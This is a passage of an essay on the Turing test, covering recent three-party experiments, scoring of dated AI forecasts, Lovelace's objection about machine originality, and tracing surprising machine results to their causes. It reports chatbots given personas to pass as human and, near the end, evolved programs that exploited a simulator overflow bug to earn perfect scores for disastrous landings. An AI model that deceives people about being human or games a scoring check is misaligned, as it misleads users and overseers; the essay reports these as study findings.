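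Another complaint about online experiments is that nobody knows what is happening around the players. A questioner might take a phone call halfway through a game. Such distractions should make verdicts more random and pull scores towards 50%, which could help a weak program but can't account for a score of 73%.

The personas have also been compared with Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old boy. In an earlier two-party experiment by Jones and others, the model was told to be "young and kind of sassy" and bad at maths, which may have led the judges to expect less. The three-party game partly guards against this, because a questioner who is willing to believe in an ignorant teenager is also talking to a real person, and will choose the machine only if the teenager is more convincing. The persona may still have concealed weaknesses in the model that a more ambitious character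 would have revealed.

Jones and Bergen have the stronger argument about the standard Turing test. GPT-4.5 passed a three-party text game with two separate groups of ordinary questioners, over more than 250 games, and two models met the 50% standard in games three times as long. Temtsin and colleagues are right that this is not exactly the game Turing described, but his description leaves so much open that any experiment, including theirs, has to add rules. Their result is a good reason not to extend Jones and Bergen's claim to games without a time limit, and neither team has tested a machine against experts who were trying to expose it.

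### Judging single answers, in words and pictures

Other experiments ask people to judge one partner or one answer at a time. The largest, an online game called "Human or Not?", had about 1.5 million players, according to *A Rigorous Turing Test*. Players chatted for two minutes, then guessed whether their partner was human. When the partner was a chatbot, they guessed correctly 60% of the time.

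Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues tested vision as well as language in *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in October 2026. They collected answers from 636 people and 37 AI programs, and had 1,916 human judges and 10 AI judges decide which came from people and which from AI in 72,191 tests. The language tasks were captioning a picture, giving the first word that comes to mind in response to another word, and holding a conversation. The vision tasks, according to Harvard D3, were naming the dominant colour of a scene, naming three objects in it, and producing the sequence of points a person's eyes would move through.

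A preprint of the study, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, gives the human judges' results for the language tasks. Half the answers came from people and half from programs.

| Task | Human answers judged human | AI answers judged human |
|---|---|---|
| Picture captions | 67% | 54% |
| Word association | 58% | 53% |
| Conversation | 66% | 53% |

The programs scored above 50% on all three tasks, but real people scored 5 to 13 points higher. The judges said "human" more often than "AI", which raised everyone's score. When judges see one answer at a time, the machine's score therefore has to be compared with the score of real people in the same test. In a three-party game, the questioner compares the machine with a person directly, so 50% is a fair standard there.

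These figures are averages over programs of very different quality. Judges recognised ClipCap's captions as machine-made 60% of the time, but BLIP's only 37% of the time. They also recognised programs more often in conversations about technology than in conversations about music.

Most of the judges only read conversations and could not ask questions. A transcript that fools readers is weak evidence that the program would pass if judges could question it. An earlier version of the study, which Zhang, Dellaferrera and colleagues first posted in 2022, describes a live three-party game with GPT-3.5-Turbo, one of the models behind the original ChatGPT. Questioners chose their own topics, could ask between one and twenty questions, and identified the machine every time.

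Zhang and colleagues also gave the language tests to 33 AI experts, who recognised machine answers more accurately than the other judges did. Jones and Bergen had found no such advantage among participants who said they knew a lot about language models, but they relied on self-reports and did not recruit experts. A machine that passes with ordinary questioners may well fail with experts.

The vision tasks test only small parts of seeing. A program that names the objects in a photograph as a person would is still very far from the robot in Harnad's Total Turing Test. The Loebner contest ended in 2019 without anyone winning its gold medal, and Temtsin and colleagues know of no technology that could pass the total test.

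Zhang and colleagues trained AI judges to recognise machine answers, and even simple ones did better than the human judges, so the machine answers must have contained clues that people missed. General-purpose chatbots seem to miss such clues too. Qubit's *Az AI sem ismeri fel az AI-t a fordított Turing-teszten* (2026) reports an experiment at Université Paris Cité in which seven chatbots from 2025 could each ask a hidden partner up to ten questions. The partner was either one of 20 volunteers or another chatbot.

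The chatbot questioners called their partner human in 218 of the 238 tests, including 123 of the 140 with a person (88%) and 95 of the 98 with a machine (97%). Their accuracy with people is therefore not evidence that they could tell people from machines. The three machines they identified had only brief instructions to act human, and their neat, structured answers gave them away, according to the Russian business outlet Инк. The questioners identified none of the hidden chatbots that played a 21-year-old runner who liked jazz trumpet and made typing errors.

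## Scoring the old forecasts

To score a dated forecast, one has to determine which version of the test the forecaster meant, find the earliest sound trial in which a machine passed that version, and compare the trial's date with the predicted date. If no machine has passed that version and the deadline has not arrived, the forecast stays open, even if machines have done well on easier versions.

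The date to use for a pass is March 2025, when Jones and Bergen posted the results of their five-minute tests. Press coverage of the same results came later. GeekWeek's *Era podrobionych ludzi. AI pierwszy raz w historii przeszła test Turinga* gives 19 May 2026 as the day the study appeared in PNAS, and Rao (2026), in *AI has passed the Turing test*, reported in The Week in June 2026 that two language models had passed. A machine may have been good enough before March 2025 without anyone testing it. This matters for Turing's forecast, which was about what it would be *possible* to program, but not for Kurzweil's bet, which he can win only if somebody holds the test.

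The choice of trial makes a bigger difference. If the program that fooled half its judges in 1991 counts, Turing's forecast for 2000 came true nine years early. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a program called Cleverbot did even better in a 2011 demonstration. If that counts instead, the forecast came true 11 years late. Counting from Eugene Goostman would make it 14 years late, and counting from GPT-4.5 makes it 25. The encyclopedia rejects the three older trials as too small to show how an average questioner would do, which leaves only the GPT-4.5 trial and a delay of 25 years.

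Copeland defends Turing by pointing out that "about fifty years" does not mean exactly fifty. According to the encyclopedia, however, Turing immediately went on to describe "the end of the century". In any case, 75 years is too long to call "about fifty".

### Six forecasts

The table scores each forecast on the version its maker had in mind, then on a different version that changes the result.

| Forecast | Version intended | Score on that version | Score on another version |
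|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950: about 2000 | Five minutes, average questioners, right at most 70% of the time | Wrong, about 25 years too early | Right if the 1991 contest on whimsical conversation counts |
| Turing, 1952: not before 2052 | No questions barred | Open | Wrong, at least 27 years too late, if any five-minute game with a free choice of questions counts |
| Kurzweil, 2002: by the end of 2029 | Two-hour interviews under the rules of the bet | Open | Right on the five-minute test, with more than four years to spare |
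| Kapor, 2002: not by the end of 2029 | The same two-hour interviews | Open | Wrong on the five-minute test |
| French, 1990: never | Enough questions about unconscious associations | Open | Wrong on the five-minute test |
| Baum survey, 2009: 50% chance by 2040 | One hour for those who asked; otherwise not fixed | Open | Median 15 years too late on the five-minute test |

A machine that survived an unrestricted interrogation tomorrow would refute both Turing's 1952 forecast and French's "never". Nobody can confirm Turing's forecast before 2052, or French's at any date. Kapor's and Kurzweil's forecasts will both be resolved by the end of 2029.

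Kurzweil's forecast is older than the bet. La Nación's *Es científico, trabajó en Google y predice que en 2029 los humanos* reports that he predicted in 1999 that a machine would pass within thirty years, and that he now thinks the forecast may have been conservative. If a machine passes in 2027, he wins the bet, but 2029 would be two years too late as an estimate of the most likely year.

The 2009 survey looks more accurate when judged by its whole range, because March 2025 falls between its median dates for a 10% and a 90% chance.

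French's forecast is the hardest to score, because people rarely run the long interrogation he described. The word-association task in Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) is fairly close to his kind of question. At the rates found in that task, judges would label about 58 of 100 answers "human" for a person and 53 for an average program, a gap that luck could easily hide. Over 1,000 answers, the counts would be about 580 and 530, and luck would seldom hide that gap. So French may still be right about a very long test.

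Careful writers also mix up versions of the test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy judged that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, was not close to passing, partly because it neither perceived nor acted. Perception and action belong to extended versions, and GPT-4.5 passed in text less than five years later. Turing also predicted that by 2000 people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. The encyclopedia finds this plausibly true, since many educated people were by then discussing the possibility. But Turing predicted more than discussion, so "partly right" seems fairer.

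### Scoring a probability

Someone who gives a 70% chance of a pass isn't simply right or wrong. The Brier score measures how far a stated probability was from what happened:

Brier score = (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible forecast scores 1, and a 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way.

In October 2025, for example, the combined Metaculus forecast on Barnett's question about the Kapor–Kurzweil bet was 85%. If a machine wins the bet for Kurzweil, that forecast will score (0.85 − 1)² = 0.0225. The table also includes the site's much lower forecast from May 2020.

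| Forecast | Score if a machine passes | Score if none does |
|---|---|---|
| 26% (May 2020) | 0.55 | 0.07 |
| 85% (October 2025) | 0.02 | 0.72 |

Because the score squares the gap between forecast and outcome, a forecaster can expect the lowest, and so best, score by stating the probability she believes. If she believes the chance is 85% and says so, she should expect a score of 0.85 × 0.0225 + 0.15 × 0.7225 = 0.1275. If she exaggerates and says 100%, or plays safe and says 70%, she should expect 0.15.

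One event is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. The 2009 respondents' 10% for 2020 scores a good 0.01, because no machine had passed by then. A straight line from their 10% in 2020 to their 50% in 2040 gives 20% for 2025. If the five-minute test counts, that forecast scores a poor 0.64, although both figures come from the same set of beliefs. A fair judgment of forecasters requires their scores on many questions, with forecasts made equally far in advance. Kapor and Kurzweil can't have Brier scores unless someone guesses how sure each was, because the rules of their bet record no probabilities.

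### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

Six famous forecasts are too few to show whether forecasters share a bias. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. They blur the difference between reaching human-level AI and passing the Turing test. One of their examples of a dated forecast is that an AI "will pass the Turing test by 2000", which leaves out the five minutes of questioning and the 70% identification rate that Turing specified.

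Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, the year a forecaster gave a 50% chance, or the median expert's answer when a source collected several opinions. A survey of dozens of people therefore counted as one prediction. Phrases like "within thirty years" required judgement, because they could describe either a range or a deadline.

The predicted dates commonly differed by fifty years. But 34 of the 95 predictions (36%) put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years ahead. A twenty-year forecast makes the work sound urgent, and the forecaster will probably have changed jobs before anyone can check it. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the theory that experts expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. They rejected it because only 12 of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy fell within five years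 of the expected death.

The researchers had expected poor forecasts, because experts do best at repeated tasks with quick feedback, and someone who predicts human-level AI gets no feedback for decades. They found that 15 predictions which had already failed clustered in much the same way as the rest. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a prediction could be in the failed group only if its date had passed, which excluded most predictions with long waits.

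Their most quoted result was that experts and non-experts made nearly identical predictions. Of 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) fell in the range of 16 to 25 years, compared with 13 (39%) of 33 non-expert predictions.

### The misread column

Grace (2016) showed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that this comparison was a mistake. The published spreadsheet had a column for how each forecaster had arrived at the date, but none for whether the forecaster was an expert. One possible entry in that column was "expert authority", which exactly 62 predictions had and 33 did not. The label apparently covered experts who relied on intuition and outsiders who relied on experts. An AI researcher who argued from a model would have counted as a "non-expert".

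Five people, including Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, confirmed that he had coded the data one way and that a misunderstanding followed. He added that Grace could find the error only because the data were public.

AI Impacts, where Grace worked, had already divided the forecasters into four groups for a graph. Armstrong calculated new percentages for these groups, and Grace published them.

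| Forecasters | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups differ a good deal, though Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse. AGI researchers chose the 10-to-25-year range twice as often as other AI researchers did. As at the 2009 conference, this may be because optimists join the field, not because AGI researchers know more. The correction removes the evidence that expertise makes no difference to the dates people give, but it doesn't show that experts are more accurate, which nobody could have checked in 2016.

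The predictions still cluster, but less tightly. In the original analysis, 36% of them fell within a ten-year span, and in the new one the same share is spread over about fifteen years.

### Has the two-decade habit ended?

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, ask whether forecasters have stopped placing human-level AI about two decades away. A large survey of AI researchers in 2023 gave a median of 2047, thirteen years earlier than the same survey a year before. Since 2047 was still 24 years off, the review leaves the question open. (It also repeats the finding that experts are "indistinguishable" from non-experts, ten years after Grace's correction.)

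The earlier surveys help show whether researchers always say "two decades". If they did, their predicted date would recede by about a year every year. But the median was 45 years ahead in the 2016 survey and 38 in 2022, and it entered the 15-to-25-year range only in 2023. Predicting two decades was a habit of people who published their own forecasts, and much less of researchers who answered large surveys. Sarma and colleagues report that the Metaculus crowd's median for AGI passed through the whole range, falling from 50 years away in 2020 to less than ten by 2025, although the site's definition of AGI is easier to meet than many others.

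A better test will come in the 2030s. In 2033, the researchers' median forecast of 2047 will be only 14 years away. If machines still fall short of human level then and researchers have moved their median to 2055, they will have returned to postponing the date as it approaches.

### Which assumptions failed

More than half of the 24 entries in AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* (2015, since updated) rest at least partly on hardware trends. In 1970 the statistician I. J. Good predicted human-level AI for 1993, give or take a decade. In 1978 the roboticist Hans Moravec expected cheap hardware as powerful as a brain within ten years, and thinking machines at about the same time if software "kept pace". Both dates passed without such machines. Sarma and colleagues conclude that algorithms, data and training methods matter independently of hardware.

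A list of expired dates makes forecasters look more optimistic than they were, because it includes only dates that were too early. We can't tell that a date is too late until the event happens. A machine has passed the five-minute Turing test, so errors in both directions are visible. Turing was 25 years too early, and the median respondent in 2009 was 15 years too late.

Turing made two errors about storage that partly cancelled out. He probably far underestimated how much a machine would need. LLaMa-3.1, which passed the five-minute test, has 405 billion adjustable numbers. At 16 binary digits each, they fill 6.5 × 10^12 digits, about 6,500 times his estimate. He also far underestimated how fast storage would grow. If it had grown only a hundredfold every fifty years, as his forecast required, no machine could have held LLaMa-3.1 until about 2095.

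Kurzweil made the opposite mistake and overestimated what a machine would need to pass. In a passage that AI Impacts quotes, he expected a pass once engineers had the hardware and software "to fully emulate human intelligence". Language models passed the short test without doing that. If he wins his bet in 2029, he will have predicted the date well but been largely wrong about how machines would pass.

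Armstrong and Sotala distinguish "grind", meaning steady work, from insight. People estimate how long grind will take fairly well, but they can't predict when somebody will have a new idea. Even the predicted release dates of video games are seldom wildly wrong. Turing and Kurzweil both treated the software as grind. A forecast that depends on an idea nobody has had yet should give a much wider range of dates.

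Armstrong's *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* draws a similar lesson from a later set of case studies, and adds that models generally do better than expert judgement. A reader objected that the researchers had picked at least one of their cases because it had turned out to be partly right. The same objection applies to the six forecasts above, which people remember for being bold or for coming close. Models still have the clear advantage that their errors can be measured. Turing wrote down his figure for storage, so we can see how far off it was.

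Sceptics who doubted that a machine would pass by 2000 were right about the date, but that doesn't make their reasons right. French thought a machine would fail because it had not lived a human life. Machines would also have failed in 2000 if programmers lacked the right methods and enough storage, so the failure didn't support his explanation over that one. In 2025 a program with no body or childhood passed a five-minute test, which refutes his explanation for tests of that length.

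If Kapor wins his bet, his reasons will need the same check. The judges might catch the computer because it can't talk convincingly about having a body, which would support his argument. Or he might win because nobody entered a model that would pose as human, a result unrelated to his argument.

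## Why surprise was offered as evidence

Besides his forecast for 2000, Turing made many small forecasts about what his own machines would do next, and by his account these were often wrong too. In 1950 he used these errors to answer Lovelace's objection that a machine originates nothing. A guess can be wrong because the machine did something remarkable or because the guesser was careless, so it isn't obvious that his surprises counted against her objection.

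### What Lovelace was describing

In *Notes by the Translator*, Lovelace warned readers against exaggerated ideas of the Analytical Engine. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything", though it "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform". It would have taken its orders from punched cards, like the looms that wove patterned silk. Babbage had lectured on the engine in Turin in 1840, and the engineer Luigi Menabrea published an account in French two years later. Lovelace translated it in 1843 and added notes longer than the original, working closely with Babbage.

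Lovelace thought people had to know which operations to order, but did not need to work out the results beforehand. Her example was some 295 figures describing irregularities in the moon's motion, which astronomers had calculated separately. Only 101 of their results agreed exactly. The engine would remove such errors, so its results would have surprised at least some of the astronomers.

Lovelace wrote that people might invent mathematical laws at random and obtain results they "might not otherwise have thought of obtaining", though she doubted this would be of much use. She also thought the Analytical Engine might compose elaborate music if someone could express the relations between musical notes in a suitable form. A surprising result would therefore not have contradicted her, because in her view the originality still lay with the person who knew how to instruct the engine.

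### From originating to surprising

Turing took Lovelace's remark from Douglas Hartree, a physicist and computing pioneer. Hartree disliked the phrase "electronic brain", and in 1946 he told The Times that computers could do only what their operators instructed. According to Gonçalves, Hartree strengthened the point in a 1949 book by quoting Lovelace, and was apparently the first computer pioneer of the century to acknowledge her work. Gonçalves's *Lady Lovelace's Objection* describes a longer dispute, in which Hartree emphasised the machines' speed and Turing emphasised their potential to outdo people intellectually.

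Hartree added that a machine might one day learn or "think for itself", and Turing agreed. Turing thought Lovelace had merely lacked evidence that machines could originate anything. He argued that if any digital machine could, the Analytical Engine could too, given enough storage and speed, because a suitable program would make it mimic that machine. This shows that the engine's design was no obstacle, but it doesn't show that any machine can originate something.

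Turing then reworded the objection twice, first as the claim that a machine can "never do anything really new". He replied that nobody can be certain their own original work didn't grow from something they were taught, or from following well-known principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that people's biology and genes may constrain them much as a program constrains a machine. This is a good answer to anyone who expects machines to create from nothing, since people can't do that either. But we still distinguish composers from copyists, and the reply doesn't show which of them a machine resembles.

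The second version of the objection is that a machine can never "take us by surprise". Turing called this a better variant because he could answer it directly. Surprise is easier to establish than originality, since a person can report being surprised, but Lovelace had not written about surprise.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* reads her differently, taking the objection to be partly about free will. On this reading, a computer's program determines what it does, whereas people feel that they choose. The article replies that human bodies may be deterministic too, in which case either freedom is compatible with determinism or people lack it as well. Surprise is irrelevant to this version of the objection, because a fully determined event can still surprise anyone who hasn't worked it out.

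### The reply, step by step

Turing answered the surprise version as follows:

1. Machines surprise him very often, largely because he works out what to expect in a hurried, slipshod way.
2. A critic will say that these surprises come from a creative mental act of his own and reflect no credit on the machine.
3. But finding something surprising takes such an act whether the source is a person, a book or a machine.
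4. People believe that machines can't surprise us because they assume that a mind presented with a fact sees all its consequences at once. This is false, and it leads them to think that there is no merit in working consequences out.

Turing's surprises refute the claim that machines never surprise anyone, but they are not impressive. In his example, he carelessly assumes that the voltage at two points is the same, then learns from the experiment that he was wrong. Bringsjord and colleagues later called this kind of surprise superficial. Surprises like these would prove something about a machine's originality only if a machine that originated nothing could never surprise anyone, and Lovelace's astronomers show that such a machine could.

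Elsewhere in the paper, Turing describes a far less predictable program, a small one on the Manchester computer that took a sixteen-figure number and returned another within two seconds. He defies anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the next one. Trying every possible number, at two seconds each, would take more than 600 million years. Yet nobody would say that the program originated its replies, so even extreme unpredictability is not enough to show that a machine has originated something.

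The critic's complaint about a "creative mental act" deserved a fuller answer than Turing gave. He said that it led back to the argument from consciousness, which holds that a machine doesn't think unless it has feelings and knows what it has done, and he considered that argument closed. But the critic may be asking only who deserves the credit. If a man misremembers the timetable and is surprised when his bus comes earlier than he expected, we can deny the bus any credit without discussing whether it is conscious.

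Turing was right, however, that a source can deserve credit for a surprise even when the audience contributes to it. A listener has to know something about music to find a modulation surprising, but the composer still deserves credit for it. This doesn't show that every source of surprise deserves credit. Turing's list includes a book, and when a novel's ending surprises us, we credit the novelist rather than the book. Lovelace could have said that a machine is like the book and its programmer like the novelist.

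Turing's remark about consequences is his best point, although Lovelace had not made the mistake he describes. All the theorems of geometry follow from a few axioms, yet we credit the mathematicians who proved them with original work. So the fact that a machine's output follows from its program doesn't settle who deserves the credit for it.

### The 1951 broadcast

Turing improved the argument in *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a talk on BBC radio in May 1951. He now said that Lovelace had described very well how people used computers. A mathematician planned the whole calculation in advance, like a military operation, and the less doubt there was about what would happen, the better. A machine used this way originated nothing, but Turing thought people could use computers in other ways.

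He also noticed that readers are tempted to add "only" to Lovelace's sentence, so that a machine can *only* do what we know how to order it to perform. He thought this was false. Barring a mechanical fault, a machine can only do what we *do* order, but we needn't know what our orders will lead to, just as people can grow a plant from seed without understanding germination.

Turing was inclined to say that a machine had originated something if its program led it to do "something interesting which we had not anticipated", rather than say that the behaviour was implicit in the program and the originality entirely the programmer's. The word "interesting" makes this much stronger than the 1950 version, because it excludes the mistaken voltage and probably the sixteen-figure numbers.

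The other condition still causes trouble, because it depends on who "we" are. Suppose Nadia writes a program that designs knitting patterns, and it produces a beautiful one that she had not foreseen. Her colleague Owen had worked through the program on paper the week before and knew exactly what it would produce. By Turing's rule, the machine originated the pattern if "we" means Nadia but not if it means Owen, although the program and the pattern are the same. One could require instead that nobody with the maker's resources *could* have foreseen the result, but then a machine could stop counting as original just because its makers got a faster computer on which to test it.

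### Machines that learn

Turing had another reply, which doesn't depend on surprise. He compared an idea given to a mind with a neutron entering an atomic pile. In a small pile the disturbance dies away, but in a large enough one it keeps growing. Suppose each idea prompts 0.8 of a further idea on average. One idea from outside leads to five in all (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 and so on). If each prompts more than one, the series can continue without limit. Turing thought a small proportion of human minds worked like this, and he asked whether a machine could too. By this account, a machine originates something when it produces much more than anyone put in, whether or not anyone expected it to. He admitted that the comparison was not a convincing argument.

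Turing's argument about teaching is more substantial. In ordinary computing, the programmer tries to have a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. The teacher of a learning machine often has no such picture, but may still be able to predict its behaviour to some extent. Turing therefore found it strange to say that the machine can only do what we know how to order it to do.

Not knowing what answer a machine will give is different from not knowing how it will reach it. Someone who orders the engine to calculate the moon's motion knows the method but not the answer. A teacher may confidently expect a trained machine to recognise a face without knowing how it will do so. The first person may well be surprised and the teacher may not be, but the teacher's case is stronger evidence against Lovelace's objection because nobody told the machine which steps to take.

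A teacher's ignorance of how a machine does something doesn't prove that the machine is original. Turing remarked that most of the programs we could give a machine would make it behave in ways that look senseless or completely random. He thought that intelligent behaviour departs only slightly from the strict discipline of calculation. The teacher's ignorance is therefore evidence of originality only if the machine also does something worthwhile.

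### Surprise without originality, and originality without surprise

Delacroix (2021), in *Computing Machinery, Surprise and Originality*, objects to translating "originate" into "surprise" at all, with two examples that seem decisive. A rainbow may surprise us although it originates nothing, so surprise is not sufficient for origination. A friend may prove an original theorem without surprising anyone who knows how good she is, so surprise is not necessary either.

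Delacroix also divides surprises in two ways. A trivial surprise shows only that someone failed to predict something, whereas a non-trivial one makes people reconsider how they understand themselves or the world. Surprises can be "co-produced" or not, depending on whether they come partly from somebody's effort to be original. She treats both distinctions as matters of degree, but together they give four rough types.

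| | Trivial: a prediction failed | Non-trivial: someone's understanding changed |
|---|---|---|
| **No effort to be original** | Turing's mistaken voltage | Move 37 by AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go |
| **Effort to be original** | An experimental poem that a reader finds merely odd | A painting that changes how people see a familiar place |

Delacroix argues that only the last type of surprise connects Lovelace's point about originality with Turing's question about thinking. No Go expert had anticipated the value of AlphaGo's move 37, and it led experts to question strategies they had taken for granted. She still denies that AlphaGo originated anything. The move was one of many the rules allow, and in her view the originality came from the experts when they saw what it meant.

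That last claim is open to Turing's reply about mental acts. If a human champion had played move 37, other experts would have needed just as much skill to see its importance, and we would still credit the champion. So the reason to deny AlphaGo credit has to be that it wasn't trying to be original, not that the experts contributed. Here Delacroix seems to use two standards. She says that people have originated something only if their work has a future, for example by starting a new practice, but also that originality as an effort doesn't depend on success. Move 37 meets the first standard but fails the second, because AlphaGo made no such effort. Someone who cares about results will give AlphaGo more credit than she does.

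She answers the argument from learning by distinguishing different kinds of independence. A pupil who has mastered long division can work alone, but creative independence means being able to question and change the rules. Originality also requires interpreting other people's expectations well enough to challenge them and still make sense to those people. She thinks learning machines have only the pupil's kind of independence. Her standard for creativity is demanding, since a mathematician can prove an original theorem without changing the rules of proof.

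Surprise at what a machine can do is different again from surprise at what it has produced. Most of the public could not judge move 37, and were surprised that a program could surprise experts. *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?* (2025) uses Turing's reply to defend researchers who use language models to analyse material such as interviews. It reports that these researchers are often surprised when a model finds themes that human researchers have also found. Those themes are not new, so this surprise is evidence of competence and not of originality. The paper then asks a better question, which doesn't mention surprise, about whether the system produces novel, informative and useful insights.

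### Can a machine be surprised by us?

Delacroix (2017), in *Can 'Digital Computers' Be Surprised by Us?*, had already proposed reversing Turing's question to ask whether we can surprise machines. On her account, producing original work and being surprised by someone else's both require a grasp of the expectations that the work upsets. A machine that we could surprise in this way might eventually be able to originate something.

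Engineers already measure a kind of surprise in machines. One measure, which comes from Claude Shannon's theory of information, depends on how improbable an observation was:

surprise in bits = log₂(1 ÷ probability)

Another measure of surprise is how far the observation changes the machine's beliefs. Suppose a coin lands heads ten times in a row. The chance of this is 1 in 1,024 for an observer who is certain the coin is fair, which gives 10 bits of surprise, but her beliefs don't change at all. A second observer, who had allowed a 1% chance that the coin has two heads, finds the run less improbable, at about 6.5 bits, but is now 91% sure that the coin has two heads.

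Delacroix accepts that such measures help machines learn in changing surroundings, but neither shows whether anyone was trying to be original. She concluded in 2021 that machines lacked the necessary skill in interpretation. That was before the language models that matched people in the San Diego experiments, so her conclusion needs rechecking. This would be hard, because a chatbot can easily print that it is astonished. An examiner would have to see whether the machine then revised its other opinions as a surprised person would, and Delacroix doubts that any game-style test could capture the ability.

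### New sentences in ordinary talk

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends Turing with an argument that doesn't need surprise as evidence. People originate something nearly every time they talk, because they produce new sentences that suit the circumstances. If that is origination, the imitation game already tests for it, because a questioner can ask about anything, such as what to do about a burnt pan, and the machine has to give a fitting answer.

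By this standard, the language models that passed the Turing test in San Diego originated a good deal, most of it unsurprising small talk. Another advantage of the defence is that we don't have to set stricter requirements for machines than we set for people in everyday life.

Its weakness is that new and fitting output may not be enough. In the same note in which she denied that the engine originates anything, Lovelace explained how it could calculate the Bernoulli numbers, an important mathematical sequence, using each result to find the next. If it ran long enough, it would produce a correct number that nobody had ever calculated. That number would be new and exactly what the circumstances required, yet she would have credited the people who devised the method. The imaginary machine that looks up every reply in a table raises the same difficulty, because its sentences may suit the conversation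 perfectly, but whoever compiled the table wrote them.

The encyclopedia's defence therefore depends on a difference between a remark in conversation and the next Bernoulli number. The best candidate is that people gave the engine a complete method for finding the number, but nobody gives a speaker a formula for the next remark. A language model isn't given one either, because its makers write only the procedure by which it learns.

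### The version that survives

The version of the argument that holds up combines Turing's reply about learning machines with his remark about consequences. If a machine produces something new and worthwhile by a method its makers neither supplied nor knew, they can't claim all the credit just because they built it. They also can't claim it on the grounds that the result was implicit in the program, just as Euclid can't claim credit for every later theorem that follows from his axioms.

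This is a weaker conclusion than Turing wanted. It doesn't show that the machine understands what it has produced, and someone else may deserve the credit. A language model learns from what millions of people have written, so a striking sentence may be one that a stranger published years ago. The model's makers would be surprised to see it, even though the model didn't come up with it.

Surprise plays only a small part in this argument. It suggests that the makers did not deliberately put the result in, but a record of what they did put in would be better evidence. If a team trained a machine to find new proofs and fully expected it to succeed, their lack of surprise when it did would not count against the machine.

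## Finding what caused the surprise

To find out what a machine's makers put in, someone has to trace the surprising result to its cause. The hardware may have failed, or the code may contain an error. The makers may have stated the goal badly, so that the machine met it in a way they didn't want. If none of these explains the result, it may be a consequence of the rules that nobody had worked out, something found by a search, or something the machine learned from data. Faults are worth checking for first, because they are usually easier to test for and a result that depends on one rarely proves much.

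Many well-documented surprises come from digital evolution, in which a researcher starts with many random programs or designs, scores each one, copies the best with small random changes, and repeats this for many generations. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) presents 32 first-hand stories of such surprises. They were chosen from 90 submissions as "greatest hits", so they show what can happen but not how often it does. The paper also warns that people who already know an outcome overestimate how predictable it was. Anyone who hopes to learn from a surprise should therefore write down what they expect before running the program.

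### A proof that no computer found

The most basic check is whether the machine produced the result at all. For years people cited a proof about isosceles triangles, which have two equal sides, as evidence that computers can be creative. The theorem is that the angles at the base are equal. Schoolbooks usually draw a line down the middle and show that the two halves are congruent, meaning the same size and shape. The proof credited to a computer draws no line. ThatsMaths' *Pons Asinorum* (2012) sets it out for a triangle ABC in which AB equals AC. Compare the triangle with its own mirror image, ACB:

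1. AB in the triangle equals AC in the mirror image.
2. AC in the triangle equals AB in the mirror image.
3. The angle at A is the same in both.

Two sides and the angle between them match, so the triangle is congruent to its mirror image, and angle B equals angle C.

The AI researcher Seymour Papert traced the story's origin in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, an unfinished reply to the philosopher. At the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, Marvin Minsky proposed some rules by which a program might prove geometry theorems. Before anyone had written the program, people at the workshop tried the rules by hand on this theorem and were surprised when the rules led to the mirror-image proof. As the story spread, the rules became a program, and then a computer that had invented a proof. Minsky told the New Yorker in 1981 that he had produced the proof himself by simulating a machine.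 Deakin's *From Pappus to today* quotes one retelling that contrasts the creative computer with schools that suppress creativity in children. ThatsMaths adds that at least one child gave this proof in an examination and was marked wrong.

Herbert Gelernter later used Minsky's rules in a real program, which by 1958 was proving harder theorems. The cybernetician Ross Ashby credited Gelernter's program with the triangle proof, and thought this settled forever whether a machine can produce something new. Dreyfus objected that Pappus of Alexandria had found the proof around 300 AD. But according to Papert, Gelernter never mentioned the theorem, so Ashby had also credited the wrong program.

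No machine can be credited with this proof. Lovelace would presumably have credited Minsky, who wrote the rules. The episode still shows that rules can lead to an elegant result their author did not foresee, which is part of what Ashby wanted to show. Gelernter's program is better evidence of what machines could do, because it did prove theorems, although it is not the one people tell stories about. Gelernter had built it to prove theorems, and its success was no great surprise.

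### Faults in the hardware and the code

Running the program again can help test for a hardware fault, since a temporary fault will probably not recur. If the surprising result recurs, the next step is to try another machine, because one machine's quirks can produce the same odd result every time.

Adrian Thompson's experiment shows why the second machine matters. He used digital evolution to wire up a reconfigurable chip so that it could tell a high-frequency signal from a lower one. After 5,000 generations, the circuit did this perfectly. But it worked only at the temperature of his laboratory, and it relied on manufacturing peculiarities of that one chip. When he disabled parts that had no connection to the main circuit, the circuit performed worse, apparently because those parts affected it through electromagnetic coupling. Running it again on the same chip would not have revealed any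 of this. Thompson deserves credit for the method, but neither he nor any other engineer designed the circuit.

A programmer can test whether a coding error caused a surprising result by correcting the error and seeing whether the result disappears. In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve software that would brake aircraft landing on a carrier. He expected the problem to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. The cause was an error in the simulator, which turned numbers too large to store into zero, much as a two-digit counter goes from 99 to 00. Some of the evolved programs braked so violently that the simulator recorded no force, and therefore no stress on the plane or the pilot, and gave a perfect score to landings that would have been disastrous.

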